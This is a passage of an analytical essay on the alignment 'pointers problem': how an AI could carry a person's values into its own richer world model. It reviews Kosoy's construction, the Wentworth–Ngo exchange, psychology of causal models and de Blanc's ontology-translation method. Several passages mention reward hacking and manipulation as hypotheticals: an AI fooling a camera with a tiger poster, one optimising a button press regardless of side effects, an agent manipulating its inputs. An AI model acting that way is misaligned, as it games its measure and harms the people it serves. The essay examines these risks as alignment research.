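Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under *The Pointers Problem*, thought Wentworth's picture left out that people learn. A person has a prior over many possible world models rather than one fixed model, and their utility function has to make sense in all of them, including those they have never thought of. Kosoy's construction guarantees this by restricting the prior to models that refine the person's ontology.

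It builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent also gets a reward that depends on the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation that gives some evidence about the state, so the state is a latent variable, and the reward can still depend on it.

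Kosoy loosens this model by allowing a range of probabilities where the standard version requires a single number. *Crisp supra decision processes*, an introduction to models of this kind, gives the example of conservationists protecting a population of Sumatran tigers. The population is either surviving or extinct. If they run anti-poaching patrols, the chance of extinction in a year is 6 percent. If they do nothing, it is between 8 and 20 percent, depending on how well the tigers' territories connect, which is hard to measure. In the original example, the conservationists always know whether any tigers are left. To make the population's state latent, suppose they have only photographs from automatic cameras.

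This loose model is the users' ontology. It has a set of states S_ont (surviving and extinct), a reward r for each state, and a rule T_ont that gives the range of probabilities for the next state and observation.

A hypothesis is a more detailed model with its own states S and rule T. Its interpretation map ι takes each detailed state to a state in the users' ontology. For example, one hypothesis might divide "surviving" into "surviving with 25 percent connectivity" and "surviving with 50 percent connectivity", and its map ι would take both to "surviving".

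The AI admits a hypothesis only if its dynamics fit the ontology. From any detailed state s, and for any action a, translating the predictions with ι must give something that the ontology allows:

ι(T(s, a)) ⊆ T_ont(ι(s), a)

Here ι changes the predicted states but not the observations. Kosoy says that the obvious diagram must commute, as in causal abstraction. Because she also allows hypotheses with exact probabilities, this condition has to mean that the translated prediction falls within the range, not that it fills it. She also requires ι to map the hypothesis's initial state to the ontology's initial state.

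If the chance of extinction without patrols is 20 percent at 25 percent connectivity and 8 percent at 50 percent, the hypothesis passes. The AI never considers a hypothesis in which connectivity can fall to 10 percent, where the chance of extinction is 35 percent, because that is outside the range. The reward in any hypothesis that passes is r(ι(s)), which has the same form as u(τ(x)) in causal abstraction.

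Under causal abstraction, designers take the AI's model as given and then search for a map τ, which may not exist. In Kosoy's construction, every hypothesis already has its map, so the AI can learn which hypothesis is right without adopting a model in which the users' values are undefined.

### How loose should the ontology be?

The ontology has to leave some things open. If it gave exact probabilities for everything, every hypothesis that fitted it would predict the same observations, and the AI would have nothing to learn. But a loose ontology hardly constrains ι. If it allowed every probability from 0 to 1, a hypothesis could interpret "surviving" as "the camera has a recent picture of a tiger", and the AI could then earn its reward by holding a poster of a tiger in front of the lens.

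Ranges also require a rule for making choices. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the agent maximises the lowest expected utility over the allowed distributions, as if an adversary picked among them. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and patrols cost 10. With patrols, the expected loss for the year is 6 + 10 = 16. Without them it could be as high as 20, so the cautious choice is to patrol. If the AI later learns that connectivity is 50 percent, the expected loss without patrols falls to 8, and the AI can spend the money elsewhere.

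The construction's main weakness appears when the true world doesn't refine the users' ontology. If the real chance of extinction is 35 percent, every admitted hypothesis is wrong about it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) presents the underlying theory as a remedy for cases where the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses. A loose hypothesis can hold in a world that it describes only partly. This helps with anything the ontology leaves open, but not when the world breaks the ontology's rules.

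Kosoy calls the ontology immutable. If people believe in the ghosts of their ancestors, the AI would have to map every detailed state to some mood of the ghosts, unless the ontology already allowed for there being no ghosts. The AI could never conclude that the concept was a mistake. Demski's endorsed prior allows that conclusion, which people sometimes reach themselves.

### Two hypotheses that no observation can separate

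Kosoy says that her construction leaves open what an AI can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations. The hypotheses could differ only in ι, and therefore in what they imply is valuable. Her earlier essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) includes an example in which one of two actions leads to reward under one hypothesis and the other action does under the second. The agent sees the same thing whatever it does, so it can never learn from experience which action to take.

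The essay's remedy is to attach rewards only to differences that could show up in observations. It describes a state by what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions, and requires the reward to be a continuous function of that description that respects averages, so if a state is indistinguishable from a 50/50 lottery between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. Kosoy proves that every such reward equals the average result of some experiment that is certain to end.

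The earlier friend smiles on 90 percent of days in a week of good mood and on 10 percent in a week of bad mood, and the AI only counts his smiles. As long as at least one day of the week is left, the AI can watch for one more day and assign a score of 1.125 if he smiles and −0.125 if he doesn't. When his mood is good, the average score is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. When it is bad, the average is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. Although a single score is not very informative, an agent that maximises expected utility needs only the average. The AI can therefore give his mood its proper weight in decisions without having a variable for it.

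This is a good reply to the sceptic when a value has observable consequences, even faint ones, but it doesn't help with values that have none. Kosoy's example is someone who cares about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that affects nothing. The essay also leaves open how to extend a reward defined in one person's ontology to all other ontologies, which is the problem her later construction addresses.

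### How could such an AI outperform its user?

If an AI acts on the user's prior and utility function, it is hard to see how it can do better than she does. To infer them from her behaviour, the AI has to assume that she already acts almost optimally by them, so it should make much the same choices as she does.

Kosoy's answer is that the AI can do and observe different things from the user. One of its instruments can be a programmable computer, in which case running a program is an action and the output is an observation. The AI's greater intelligence is then a special case of better equipment, and in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses than the user has. Demski gives a similar answer in *Policy Alignment*. An AI can use a planning program to solve a manager's scheduling problems if she trusts the program, but it won't if she expects the program's plans to meet the stated requirements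 and cause trouble elsewhere.

The weak point is the assumption that the user acts almost optimally. People don't, and Demski accepts that an AI would still have to separate what is irrational in their beliefs from what is real. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* also warned that an AI that succeeds by explaining its plans until people approve of them may be changing the beliefs it was supposed to follow. Judging each explanation by what people believed before hearing it avoids the simplest form of this problem, provided the AI has read those beliefs correctly.

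### Pointing with words

People already share concepts by talking, without extracting anyone's prior. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that an advanced AI will know what people mean by "happiness", and he expected it to know even what a wiser version of the speaker would want the word to refer to. Designers could then find the right variables by describing them in English. They would still face a "motivation problem", getting the AI to care about those variables, and Ngo thought it confusing to call that a problem about pointers. For example, an alien could talk with someone until it fully understood human happiness and still not care about it.

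Wentworth answered with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button. He offers to press it if the AI designs him a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means, but its training rewards the button press whether or not the design is what he meant, so it has no reason to avoid side effects that he is unlikely to notice until he has pressed the button.

Adam Shimi, another researcher, questioned whether the AI would understand in the first place. The AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover only the most efficient way to achieve fusion, while the person's concept includes safety guidelines. Physicists of different periods have likewise meant rather different things by "gravity".

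Ngo then asked Wentworth how much "pointing" was supposed to include. He imagined one alien that obeys any command it understands, another that learns only from rewards, a third that needs brain surgery, and a fourth that takes millennia of selective breeding. An English sentence is enough of a pointer for the first, but the pointer for the fourth would have to include all those years of supervision, which Ngo said makes it look like a complete plan for alignment. Wentworth replied that each case contains the same problem. The command must mention everything the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards must favour the intended thing in every relevant respect, and the surgeon must find the right neurons.

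Ngo's distinction seems useful to me, but it doesn't make Wentworth's problem go away. Designers have to solve both parts, whatever they call them.

For everyday concepts, language models have since shown that Ngo was largely right that words would be enough to pick out what people mean. A later commenter on Wentworth's post, writing about GPT-4, pointed out that a robot running such a model will pass the butter when asked. It picks the butter on the table over butter farther away, and nobody had to define butter for it. Shimi's worry also looks weaker for these systems, because they learned the phrase "fusion generator" from human writing, which discusses safety at length, and they can list the precautions if asked.

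But the person who asked for the butter can see whether it arrived. There is often no such check for a stranger's happiness, so success with butter is weak evidence about the cases that motivated the pointers problem. It also doesn't resolve the problem of the button, because a model's grasp of English doesn't determine what its training rewarded. Models that follow instructions resemble Ngo's first alien in ordinary use, but they may not when a plan that merely looks good scores higher than one that is good. That depends on how they were trained, and we can't find it out from a polite conversation with them.

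## Do people have a causal model that can be written down?

Every proposal that maps a person's causal model onto an AI's assumes that the person has one. The models in the examples so far were easy to map because somebody invented them. Nobody has recovered the equations of a real person's model, and psychologists disagree about whether people think with anything like such equations.

### What designers would have to write

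Suppose a woman believes that when her friend is happy, he usually smiles and usually writes her cheerful letters. Let H, S and L stand for "happy", "smiles" and "writes", each either 1 or 0. As an SCM, her model could be

S = H ⊕ U_S
L = H ⊕ U_L

where ⊕ means that the noise term reverses the value of H whenever the noise equals 1. Each noise term equals 1 a fifth of the time, independently of the other, and the friend is happy half of the time.

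Even for a model this small, designers need the variables, the values each can take, the mechanism that sets each variable, the probabilities of the noise, and the interventions the woman can conceive of. She has probably imagined asking her friend to smile for a photograph, which is do(S = 1), but she may never have imagined adjusting a chemical in his brain. She probably couldn't say how many values his happiness can take, and she has never thought about U_S. Designers would have to infer most of the model from her judgments.

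### The case for causal models in the head

In *A Theory of Causal Learning in Children* (2004), Gopnik and colleagues proposed that children learn causal maps of the world, which work like causal Bayes nets. A causal Bayes net has the same kind of graph as an SCM but uses probabilities instead of equations. A common experiment uses a "blicket detector", a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Children can learn whether one cause is enough or two have to combine, and they apply that lesson to new situations. *Causal learning in children* (2014) reviews evidence against the older view that young children are "precausal", including signs that toddlers recognise some psychological causes.

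Sloman's book *Causal Models* (2005) applied the same formalism to adults. According to Hagmayer's *Causal Bayes nets as psychological theories of causal reasoning* (2016), Gopnik and colleagues used the nets to work out what a rational learner would conclude from the evidence, while Sloman used them to describe the models people have in their minds. Carrying values over requires people to have such models, because somebody could reach the right conclusions without having a graph that designers could copy.

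### Judgments that break the graph's rules

The woman's model makes a prediction that psychologists can check. Because the two noise terms are independent, anyone who knows that her friend is happy learns nothing about the letter from the smile. This is an instance of the causal Markov condition, under which a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. Here, happiness mediates between the letter and the smile.

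The correct answer for a network with these probabilities, given in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, is that a happy friend writes with probability 0.8, whether or not he smiles. But in experiments on networks of this shape, people tend to give one effect a higher probability when the other is present. Rehder and Waldmann (2017) found average gaps of 0.06 and 0.15 in two conditions, and Rottman and Hastie (2016) found gaps of 0.19 and 0.13 in two studies. Park and Sloman (2013) found gaps of about 0.2 for some judgments and none for others.

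According to *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, the violations appear however people learn about the network, including from experience. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* pointed out, though, that researchers had rarely tested people who had learned a network by observing it case by case.

These errors are fairly small by the standards of natural latents. A gap of 0.15 could mean that the woman puts the probability of a letter at 0.83 if her happy friend smiles and 0.68 if he doesn't. That is a mediation error of about 0.015 bits. The redundancy error is much larger, at 0.72 bits, because a single smile leaves her quite unsure whether he is happy.

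The cause of the gap matters more than its size because it determines what designers should write. The designers may have left out a variable. For example, sociability might make a friend both smile more and write more, whatever his mood. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* discusses a similar case, in which people turn their sprinklers off when it rains, so the two causes of wet ground are related. But according to the paper, hidden causes may not explain everything. Oversleeping and a car breakdown can each make someone late for work, and it is hard to see why one would make the other less likely.

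The woman may also be unsure how strong the causal links are. Suppose she thinks a happy friend smiles with probability either 0.95 or 0.65, and writes with the same probability, and she considers the two values equally likely. If he doesn't smile, the lower value becomes more likely, so she should expect a letter with probability 0.69, compared with 0.83 if he does. It is rational for her expectations to differ by this 0.14, and designers could capture the difference by adding a variable for the strength of the links.

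Alternatively, her graph may be right, and she may stop reasoning too soon. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* tests a theory called the mutation sampler, in which people answer by imagining cases. They start with a case where everything is present or everything is absent, then change one variable at a time. If they stop early, the smile and the letter are both present or both absent in too many of the cases they have imagined. With enough steps, their answers would be correct. The sampler reproduces the violations when fitted to people's judgments, and if this explanation is right, her graph doesn't need to change.

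People also adjust too little for alternative explanations. Suppose the woman sees her friend smile at a party and then learns that a photographer had asked everyone to smile. She should become less confident that he is happy. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that people generally adjust in the right direction, but by less than the causal structure implies. This error may lead her to overestimate his happiness, but it doesn't change what she wants for him.

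Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, propose that the core meaning of a causal claim concerns what is possible, without probabilities. "A causes B" means that B occurs given A, and "A enables B" means only that B can occur given A. This theory would require a different kind of written model from an SCM, which needs an equation for B that "enables" doesn't provide. Kosoy's looser models would fit better, since they can leave the probability of B open.

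Mechanisms are probably the hardest part to elicit. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". People rated how well they understood everyday devices, and lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices work. If designers ask someone to fill in every mechanism, she will probably make some of them up. It would be better to leave gaps in the model, since she can want a toilet to flush or a friend to be happy without knowing how toilets or moods work.

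### What people keep and what they lose

People also leave things out of models they have learned well. *Learning what matters* (Shin and Gerstenberg, 2023) reported two experiments on this, and *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same data along with a third experiment.

In the first experiment, 482 participants saw black or white cubes and cylinders on a blicket detector. For the 242 people in the two main groups, either shape or colour determined whether the machine turned on. After 16 rounds of predicting whether it would, they were asked which object they had just seen. Only 45 percent were right, and another 30 percent chose an object that matched on the feature that controlled the machine but not on the other. This preference was statistically significant in the group that got no feedback on the last round (p = 0.01) and borderline in the other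 (p = 0.06). People who had seen only two rounds, too few for most of them to learn the rule, remembered the object better.

In the second experiment, 359 people predicted whether a cube sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. It always stopped at one of four positions, with the line between the second and third. Participants then had to say exactly where each cube would stop. When people who had seen 16 rounds misplaced a cube that stopped next to the line, they still put it on the correct side about 90 percent of the time. For another group, the line was between the third and fourth positions. These people mistook position 2 for position 3 more often than for position 1, the reverse of the earlier pattern, although the cubes moved in essentially the same way.

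One of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected no such bias after only four rounds, but it was already there, though weaker.

People could have produced these results by associating a colour with an outcome, without learning anything causal. The third experiment, with 239 people, tested this possibility. Participants saw where each cube started and where it ended up, but not how it got there. The ramp sloped down towards the finish line for half of them and faced the other way for the rest, though in both cases the cubes ended up on the same side as the finish line.

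The participants then predicted what would happen with ramps facing in each direction. Of the 120 who had trained with the ordinary ramp, 95 answered as if cubes slide downhill. The 119 who had trained with the backward ramp had no such obvious explanation, and they disagreed with one another. Forty-five answered as if ramps launch cubes uphill, 27 as if somebody pushes the cubes towards the line, and 7 as if cubes slide downhill. The other 40 didn't consistently fit any of these explanations.

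A model that infers one of the three stories fitted people's answers slightly better than a model that used only features (correlations of 0.97 and 0.96), and it had 7 adjustable parameters rather than 16. The feature model also failed to capture what people did when the backward ramp was turned round. This evidence that people form causal stories is decent but not conclusive, because a feature model that recorded whether the ramp had changed direction since training might have fitted too. The researchers also supplied the three stories, so the experiment doesn't explain how people come up with them.

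### One program, or a new model for each question?

If people represent only what a task requires, a fixed graph is probably the wrong thing to write down. Designers could instead write a program that expands parts of the model when a question needs them, as in the lazy evaluation that Wentworth describes. They could map the program's general rule about people to the AI's model once and reuse that mapping for any person. Answers to different questions would also be consistent, because they would come from the same program.

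The other repair gives up the single model. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build a small model for each question from whatever knowledge seems relevant. Write q for the question, K for everything the person knows and M_q for the small model. The hope is that

P(answer | M_q) ≈ P(answer | q, K)

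so that she gets nearly the answer that all her knowledge would support, with far less work.

Their system uses a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to translate the question into code, list relevant background facts and sketch which variables depend on which. The language model then writes a probabilistic program, one that makes random choices according to stated probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian inference on that program gives the answer.

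Wong and colleagues compared the system with people who read short stories about sports tournaments and judged the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy, and who would win next. In the first experiment, 78 people read full descriptions of the causes involved, and in the second, 80 people read vaguer ones. In the third, 20 people judged stories that included details invented by other participants, such as an athlete having just had an energy drink. A graph fixed in advance would have had no variable for the drink, but the system wrote a new rule that multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

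The system's average judgments generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. It also did better overall than the same language model answering without a program, especially on the stories with invented details, though the two did about equally well on the biathlon. The human data were noisy, and the system's models were too similar to each other. The system also had trouble with the order of events, such as when an injury affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it an example.

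These results support the idea that people in general build models on demand, but they are weaker evidence about any one person because the main comparisons pooled everyone's answers. They don't rule out a lazy program either, since it would also compute only what a question needs. The two repairs differ on whether a person's answers to separate questions have to agree, but Wong and colleagues looked for coherence only among answers about the same story.

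### What would the map aim at?

An abstraction map τ needs a coarse model as its target, and on the second repair each question has a different one. In the ramp experiment, for example, people need to group the four positions as {1, 2} and {3, 4} when the finish line is in its first place, and as {1, 2, 3} and {4} after it moves. Neither grouping determines the other, so a map to either one loses information needed for the other task.

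Here designers can combine the groupings. Somebody who faced both tasks would need the groups {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and τ could map to those three. The combined model would keep every distinction she uses and still merge positions 1 and 2.

Combining models is harder when the same word means different things in each. Suppose the woman is choosing a present for her friend. In the model she builds for that choice, wine makes him happy. When she worries about how much he drinks, she builds another model where wine makes him unhappy. "Happy" probably means his mood this evening in the first model and how his life is going in the second. Designers could give each model its own map and require the maps to agree wherever the models share a variable. If the maps can't agree, the designers have probably found two variables with the same name, and they have to ask her how much she cares about each.

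The map could instead target the knowledge and sense of relevance that she uses to build the small models. It would then cover questions nobody has asked her yet, which is important if an AI can do things she has never considered. But in Wong and colleagues' system, that part is a language model with 70 billion parameters. If the human version is similar, designers would have to match one opaque network to another, which a neat human model was supposed to make unnecessary.

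A person's values also affect which distinctions her models contain. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) found that people prefer simpler causal explanations as long as these leave out nothing relevant to the decision at hand. They also found that people can infer what someone values from how detailed her explanation is. Designers might learn something about a person's values from the level of detail in her models. But her models will leave out distinctions that didn't matter for the choices she had, and some of these could matter when an AI has options she didn't.

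### Whose model counts?

The people who trained with the backward ramp all saw the same kind of evidence but came away with different causal stories. Of the 79 people with a consistent story, 45 expected the cubes to go left when the ramp faced forwards, and 34 expected them to go right. If designers fitted one model to these pooled answers, it would represent the disagreement between people as noise in the mechanism and treat the direction as nearly random, which none of the three stories implies.

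The natural way to carry over values is to use each person's own model for her own values. If person i has utility function u_i and map τ_i, the AI computes u_i(τ_i(x)) for each person separately. Weighing one person's result against another's then requires a judgment about fairness, which no abstraction map provides. A shared model is easier to build and may be good enough for temperature, but it is riskier for happiness or dignity, where two people may use the same word for different things.

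Separate models don't help with the one third of the backward-ramp group whose answers fitted no story. Some may have had stories the researchers hadn't thought of, and others may have been guessing. If a person has no settled model of something, designers should record that, because any model they write for her would be partly their own invention.

### Wrong beliefs or a wrong description?

When a written model fails an abstraction test, either the person has a false belief about the world or the designers have misdescribed what the person believes. In the earlier heating example, each step actually adds 3 degrees. For the table, we assume that τ maps each temperature to itself.

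| She believes each step adds | Designers write | Fits her judgments? | Fits an accurate AI's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 5 degrees | Yes | No |
| 3 degrees | 5 degrees | No | No |
| 5 degrees | 3 degrees | No | Yes |
| 3 degrees | 3 degrees | Yes | Yes |

An abstraction test checks only the last column, so it gives the same result for the first two rows. Designers should keep the description and allow for her mistake in the first case, but correct the description in the second.

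The third row passes the test even though the description is wrong. This may be harmless for temperature, because the word still refers to the right thing. But suppose a woman wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be content, and designers who don't believe in ghosts write down "she feels comforted when she visits the shrine". That variable may map perfectly onto the AI's model, but it isn't what she cares about.

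Using a language model to write the description could make this mistake more common, because the language model may fill gaps with facts that the person doesn't know. This may have happened in the biathlon stories. Participants said they were unfamiliar with the sport, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the language model may have had more information about it than the participants did.

Designers should therefore test a description against the person before they compare it with the AI. They can ask her new questions, especially about interventions, and see whether the written model predicts her answers. If it doesn't, giving her more time may help them find out why. The mutation sampler implies that her errors should shrink as she imagines more cases, whereas a mismatch caused by a missing variable or an uncertain link would remain. Designers could also show her what the written model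 implies and ask whether she agrees, but they should record her own answer first, because explaining the model can teach it to her.

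## When neither model refines the other

Even if designers describe a person's model correctly, an AI's more detailed model may not refine it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a bird that pecks at red things. A model of the bird that distinguishes crimson from scarlet refines one that has only "red", because anybody who knows that an object is crimson also knows that it is red. But a model with more categories doesn't refine one with fewer if some of its categories cross the other's boundaries.

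### More categories with different boundaries

Suppose the world is in one of six equally likely states. A person calls the first three "good" and the last three "bad", and cares only about that difference. The AI sorts the same states into three categories, P, Q and R.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's variable | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad |
| AI's variable | P | P | Q | Q | R | R |

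The AI's variable carries more information than hers, about 1.58 bits against 1 bit. But Q covers one good state and one bad one. P and R each settle the person's variable, while Q, which comes up a third of the time, leaves it as uncertain as a coin toss. The average uncertainty is therefore

H(person's variable | AI's variable) = ⅓ · 0 + ⅓ · 1 + ⅓ · 0 = ⅓ bit

No abstraction map τ can take the AI's variable to hers. If τ sends Q to "good", it misclassifies state 4, and if it sends Q to "bad", it misclassifies state 3. No map works in the other direction either, because "good" covers all of P and half of Q. The two ontologies are cross-cutting, meaning that each contains distinctions the other lacks.

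The missing third of a bit matters most when the AI acts. An action that moves the world from state 3 to state 4 turns good into bad, but the AI's variable stays at Q. The AI could do this as a side effect of some other plan, and its model would not represent the change. Moving the world from state 2 to state 3 changes the AI's variable but nothing she cares about.

Atoms are a real case with this structure. Khalidi's *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* illustrates cross-cutting by classifying them by atomic number and by mass. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 are the same element with different mass numbers, while carbon-14 and nitrogen-14 are different elements with the same mass number. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen-14. A model that sorts atoms only by mass number cannot represent that change, even though it leaves someone who wanted carbon with less of it.

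Kosoy's construction admits only hypotheses that refine the person's ontology, which rules out pairs where neither model refines the other. Designers who start from an AI's existing model have to deal with such pairs.

### A common refinement

The most direct remedy is a third model that refines both. The smallest one here has four categories, {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. The person's variable and the AI's are both functions of the new variable, so the AI can predict with the new model and apply her utility function through an ordinary map. The new variable carries exactly a third of a bit more than the AI's old one, because it only splits Q.

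The drawback is that somebody has to find out how to tell state 3 from state 4 and how each of them behaves, which neither original model contains. This is easy for atoms, because chemists can test for carbon, but there may be no test for something like a stranger's contentment.

Whether the AI can still make the split may depend on what information it has kept. Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* reproduces diagrams of American and British cuts of beef, which divide the same animal along different lines. A butcher with a whole carcass can make either set of cuts, but once he has cut it the American way, he may be unable to produce some of the British cuts. Similarly, an AI that has stored its raw observations may be able to redraw its categories, while one that kept only P, Q and R can't.

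Wentworth has asked whether translation needs a detailed model that both sides share. If two ontologies both summarise the same low-level world, we can translate between them through the low-level details. But if one neural network learned from infrared photographs and another from ordinary ones, matching their concepts this way would require a fairly detailed outside model of the scenes that produced both sets of pictures. People don't seem to need such a model, since two people can agree on what "tree" means without a shared theory of cells.

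Wentworth described an easier and a harder version of the problem. In the easier version, both models have the same inputs and outputs, so designers can look for matching structure among their latent variables. In the harder version, the models receive different data, and a variable that is latent in one may be directly observed in the other. He expected clean matches between models to be surprisingly common but said he didn't yet know what conditions a match should satisfy.

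Psychologists' simulations suggest that a program can match the concepts in two systems using only the similarities among concepts within each system, and that information from outside the systems improves the matching. No such method can recover the third of a bit that the AI's variable lacks, but the person can help by labelling some of the cases that the AI puts in Q. If states 3 and 4 leave different traces in the AI's data, the AI can learn from her labels to split the category, and neither of them needs a detailed model of the underlying system. The AI needs a new instrument to distinguish the states if their traces are identical.

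### A common coarsening

Another option is to keep only the distinctions that can be computed from each model alone. The six-state example has none. The person groups states 1, 2 and 3 together and states 4, 5 and 6 together, and the AI groups 3 with 4, so any variable that both can compute must have the same value in all six states.

By Gács and Körner's measure, the person and the AI have no common information, even though their variables share two thirds of a bit of mutual information. If the AI had grouped state 3 with P instead, its model would have refined the person's. A single misplaced boundary can therefore leave two models with a common coarsening that carries no information.

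Coarsening works better when one model is more detailed in one area and the other covers things the first leaves out. In an example from *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), researchers want a model of a whole ecosystem but have only two models of parts of it. One covers human hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes. The other covers wolves, eagles, squirrels, red deer and fallow deer. Before combining them, the researchers have to bring both to the same level of detail, which they can do by merging the two kinds of deer.

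Ordinary causal abstraction can't relate either model to the combined one, because it requires the detailed model to account for everything in the coarse model. The paper drops that requirement and lets a detailed model match only part of the coarse one. This is useful for combining information from several sources, but it doesn't solve the six-state problem. Red and fallow deer are both deer, so the categories in the example are nested. Merging them loses a distinction that matters to anyone who cares about fallow deer in particular.

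### De Blanc's probabilistic map

If no function maps the AI's states to the person's, designers can use probabilities to relate the two sets of states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents a method for a single agent that must translate its goal when it replaces its world model. In one example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature through the motion of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

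He considered defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. But the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that values its inputs may manipulate them. So he looked for a way to translate the original goal.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models use the same actions and observations. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

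De Blanc wanted a map φ from new states to old ones that depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. φ should match models with identical structure exactly, and nearly identical ones almost exactly. Because φ is stochastic, it can assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. A second stochastic map, which he writes φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones but need not be a true inverse.

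The two maps should let each model simulate the other. Starting from a new state, the agent can translate it with φ, predict the effect of an action in the old model, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations after translation.

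To measure how close these predictions are, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

This is zero when the distributions are equal, and it becomes large when q gives a low probability to something that p considers likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns, since each column is a probability distribution. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

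Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two observation terms follow his verbal description. His printed formula has an extra map in each term, which would make the matrices in his example impossible to multiply.

The last step is to combine φ with the old utility function U. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

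(U ∘ φ)(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) · U(old state)

### The corridor that turned out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The right end has utility 1 and every other cell has utility 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

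His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, and he reported the best of ten runs.

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also noted that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the end cells, but his matrices show that it isn't true of the middle one. An agent that starts in cell 3 of the new corridor returns to cell 3 after the round trip with a probability of only 0.28.

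Even with the best maps the program found, predictions from the middle cell are poor too. If the agent steps right from cell 3, it is certain to arrive in cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and gives the right end about 0.50.

The goal survives translation because it concerns a cell that the agent can recognise by sight in both models. If the agent had instead wanted to be in the left half of the old corridor, the translated utilities of the five new cells, from left to right, would be 1, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The method's objective doesn't include U, so the method might blur a distinction that the agent cares about if doing so makes the models' predictions agree better elsewhere.

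De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies to only one class of models and takes too much computation for large models. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models divide time differently, or if their states are continuous. He also wondered whether the agent needed two models at all. Designers could give the agent a single model with utilities for only some of the states, and it would have to generalise to the rest. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

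### What it costs to value a state at one half

In the six-state example, a probabilistic map sends P to "good", R to "bad", and Q to each with probability ½. If good is worth 10 to the person and bad is worth 0, the AI values P at 10, Q at 5 and R at 0. These averages are correct as long as states 3 and 4 remain equally likely whenever the AI's variable is Q.

But the AI's own actions can change that. Suppose it has two procedures that both end in Q. The first always leaves the world in state 3. The second always leaves it in state 4 and uses slightly fewer resources. The AI values both outcomes at 5, so it picks the second, and the person loses all 10. It would make the same choice every time, so the errors wouldn't average out.

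People may also have trouble noticing the problem. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces a table in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong rates the dangers of ontological crises. He gave the highest rating to a utility function with a lot of noise added, because he thought designers would be less likely to detect it than one that is completely scrambled.

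Errors also build up when someone translates repeatedly. Wentworth has suggested testing concepts by passing them from model to model, as in a game of telephone. If we translate "good" into the AI's categories and back, using the probabilities above, it comes back as "good" with probability 5/6. After n round trips the probability is

½ + ½ · (⅔)ⁿ

After five, it is only 57 percent, barely better than guessing. An AI that often changes its ontology should therefore keep the person's original concept and translate from that each time, because retranslating a translation loses more of the concept.

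### Does causal abstraction theory have a tool for such pairs?

Most definitions of causal abstraction begin with a function from detailed states to coarse ones, so they don't apply when neither model refines the other. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), for example, requires a deterministic map from each cluster of detailed variables to a coarse variable.

Maps between causal spaces are more flexible because they can be stochastic. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* requires such a map to turn the first model's probabilities into the second's and to commute with interventions, as in causal abstraction. The map that sends Q to "good" or "bad" with equal probability meets both requirements.

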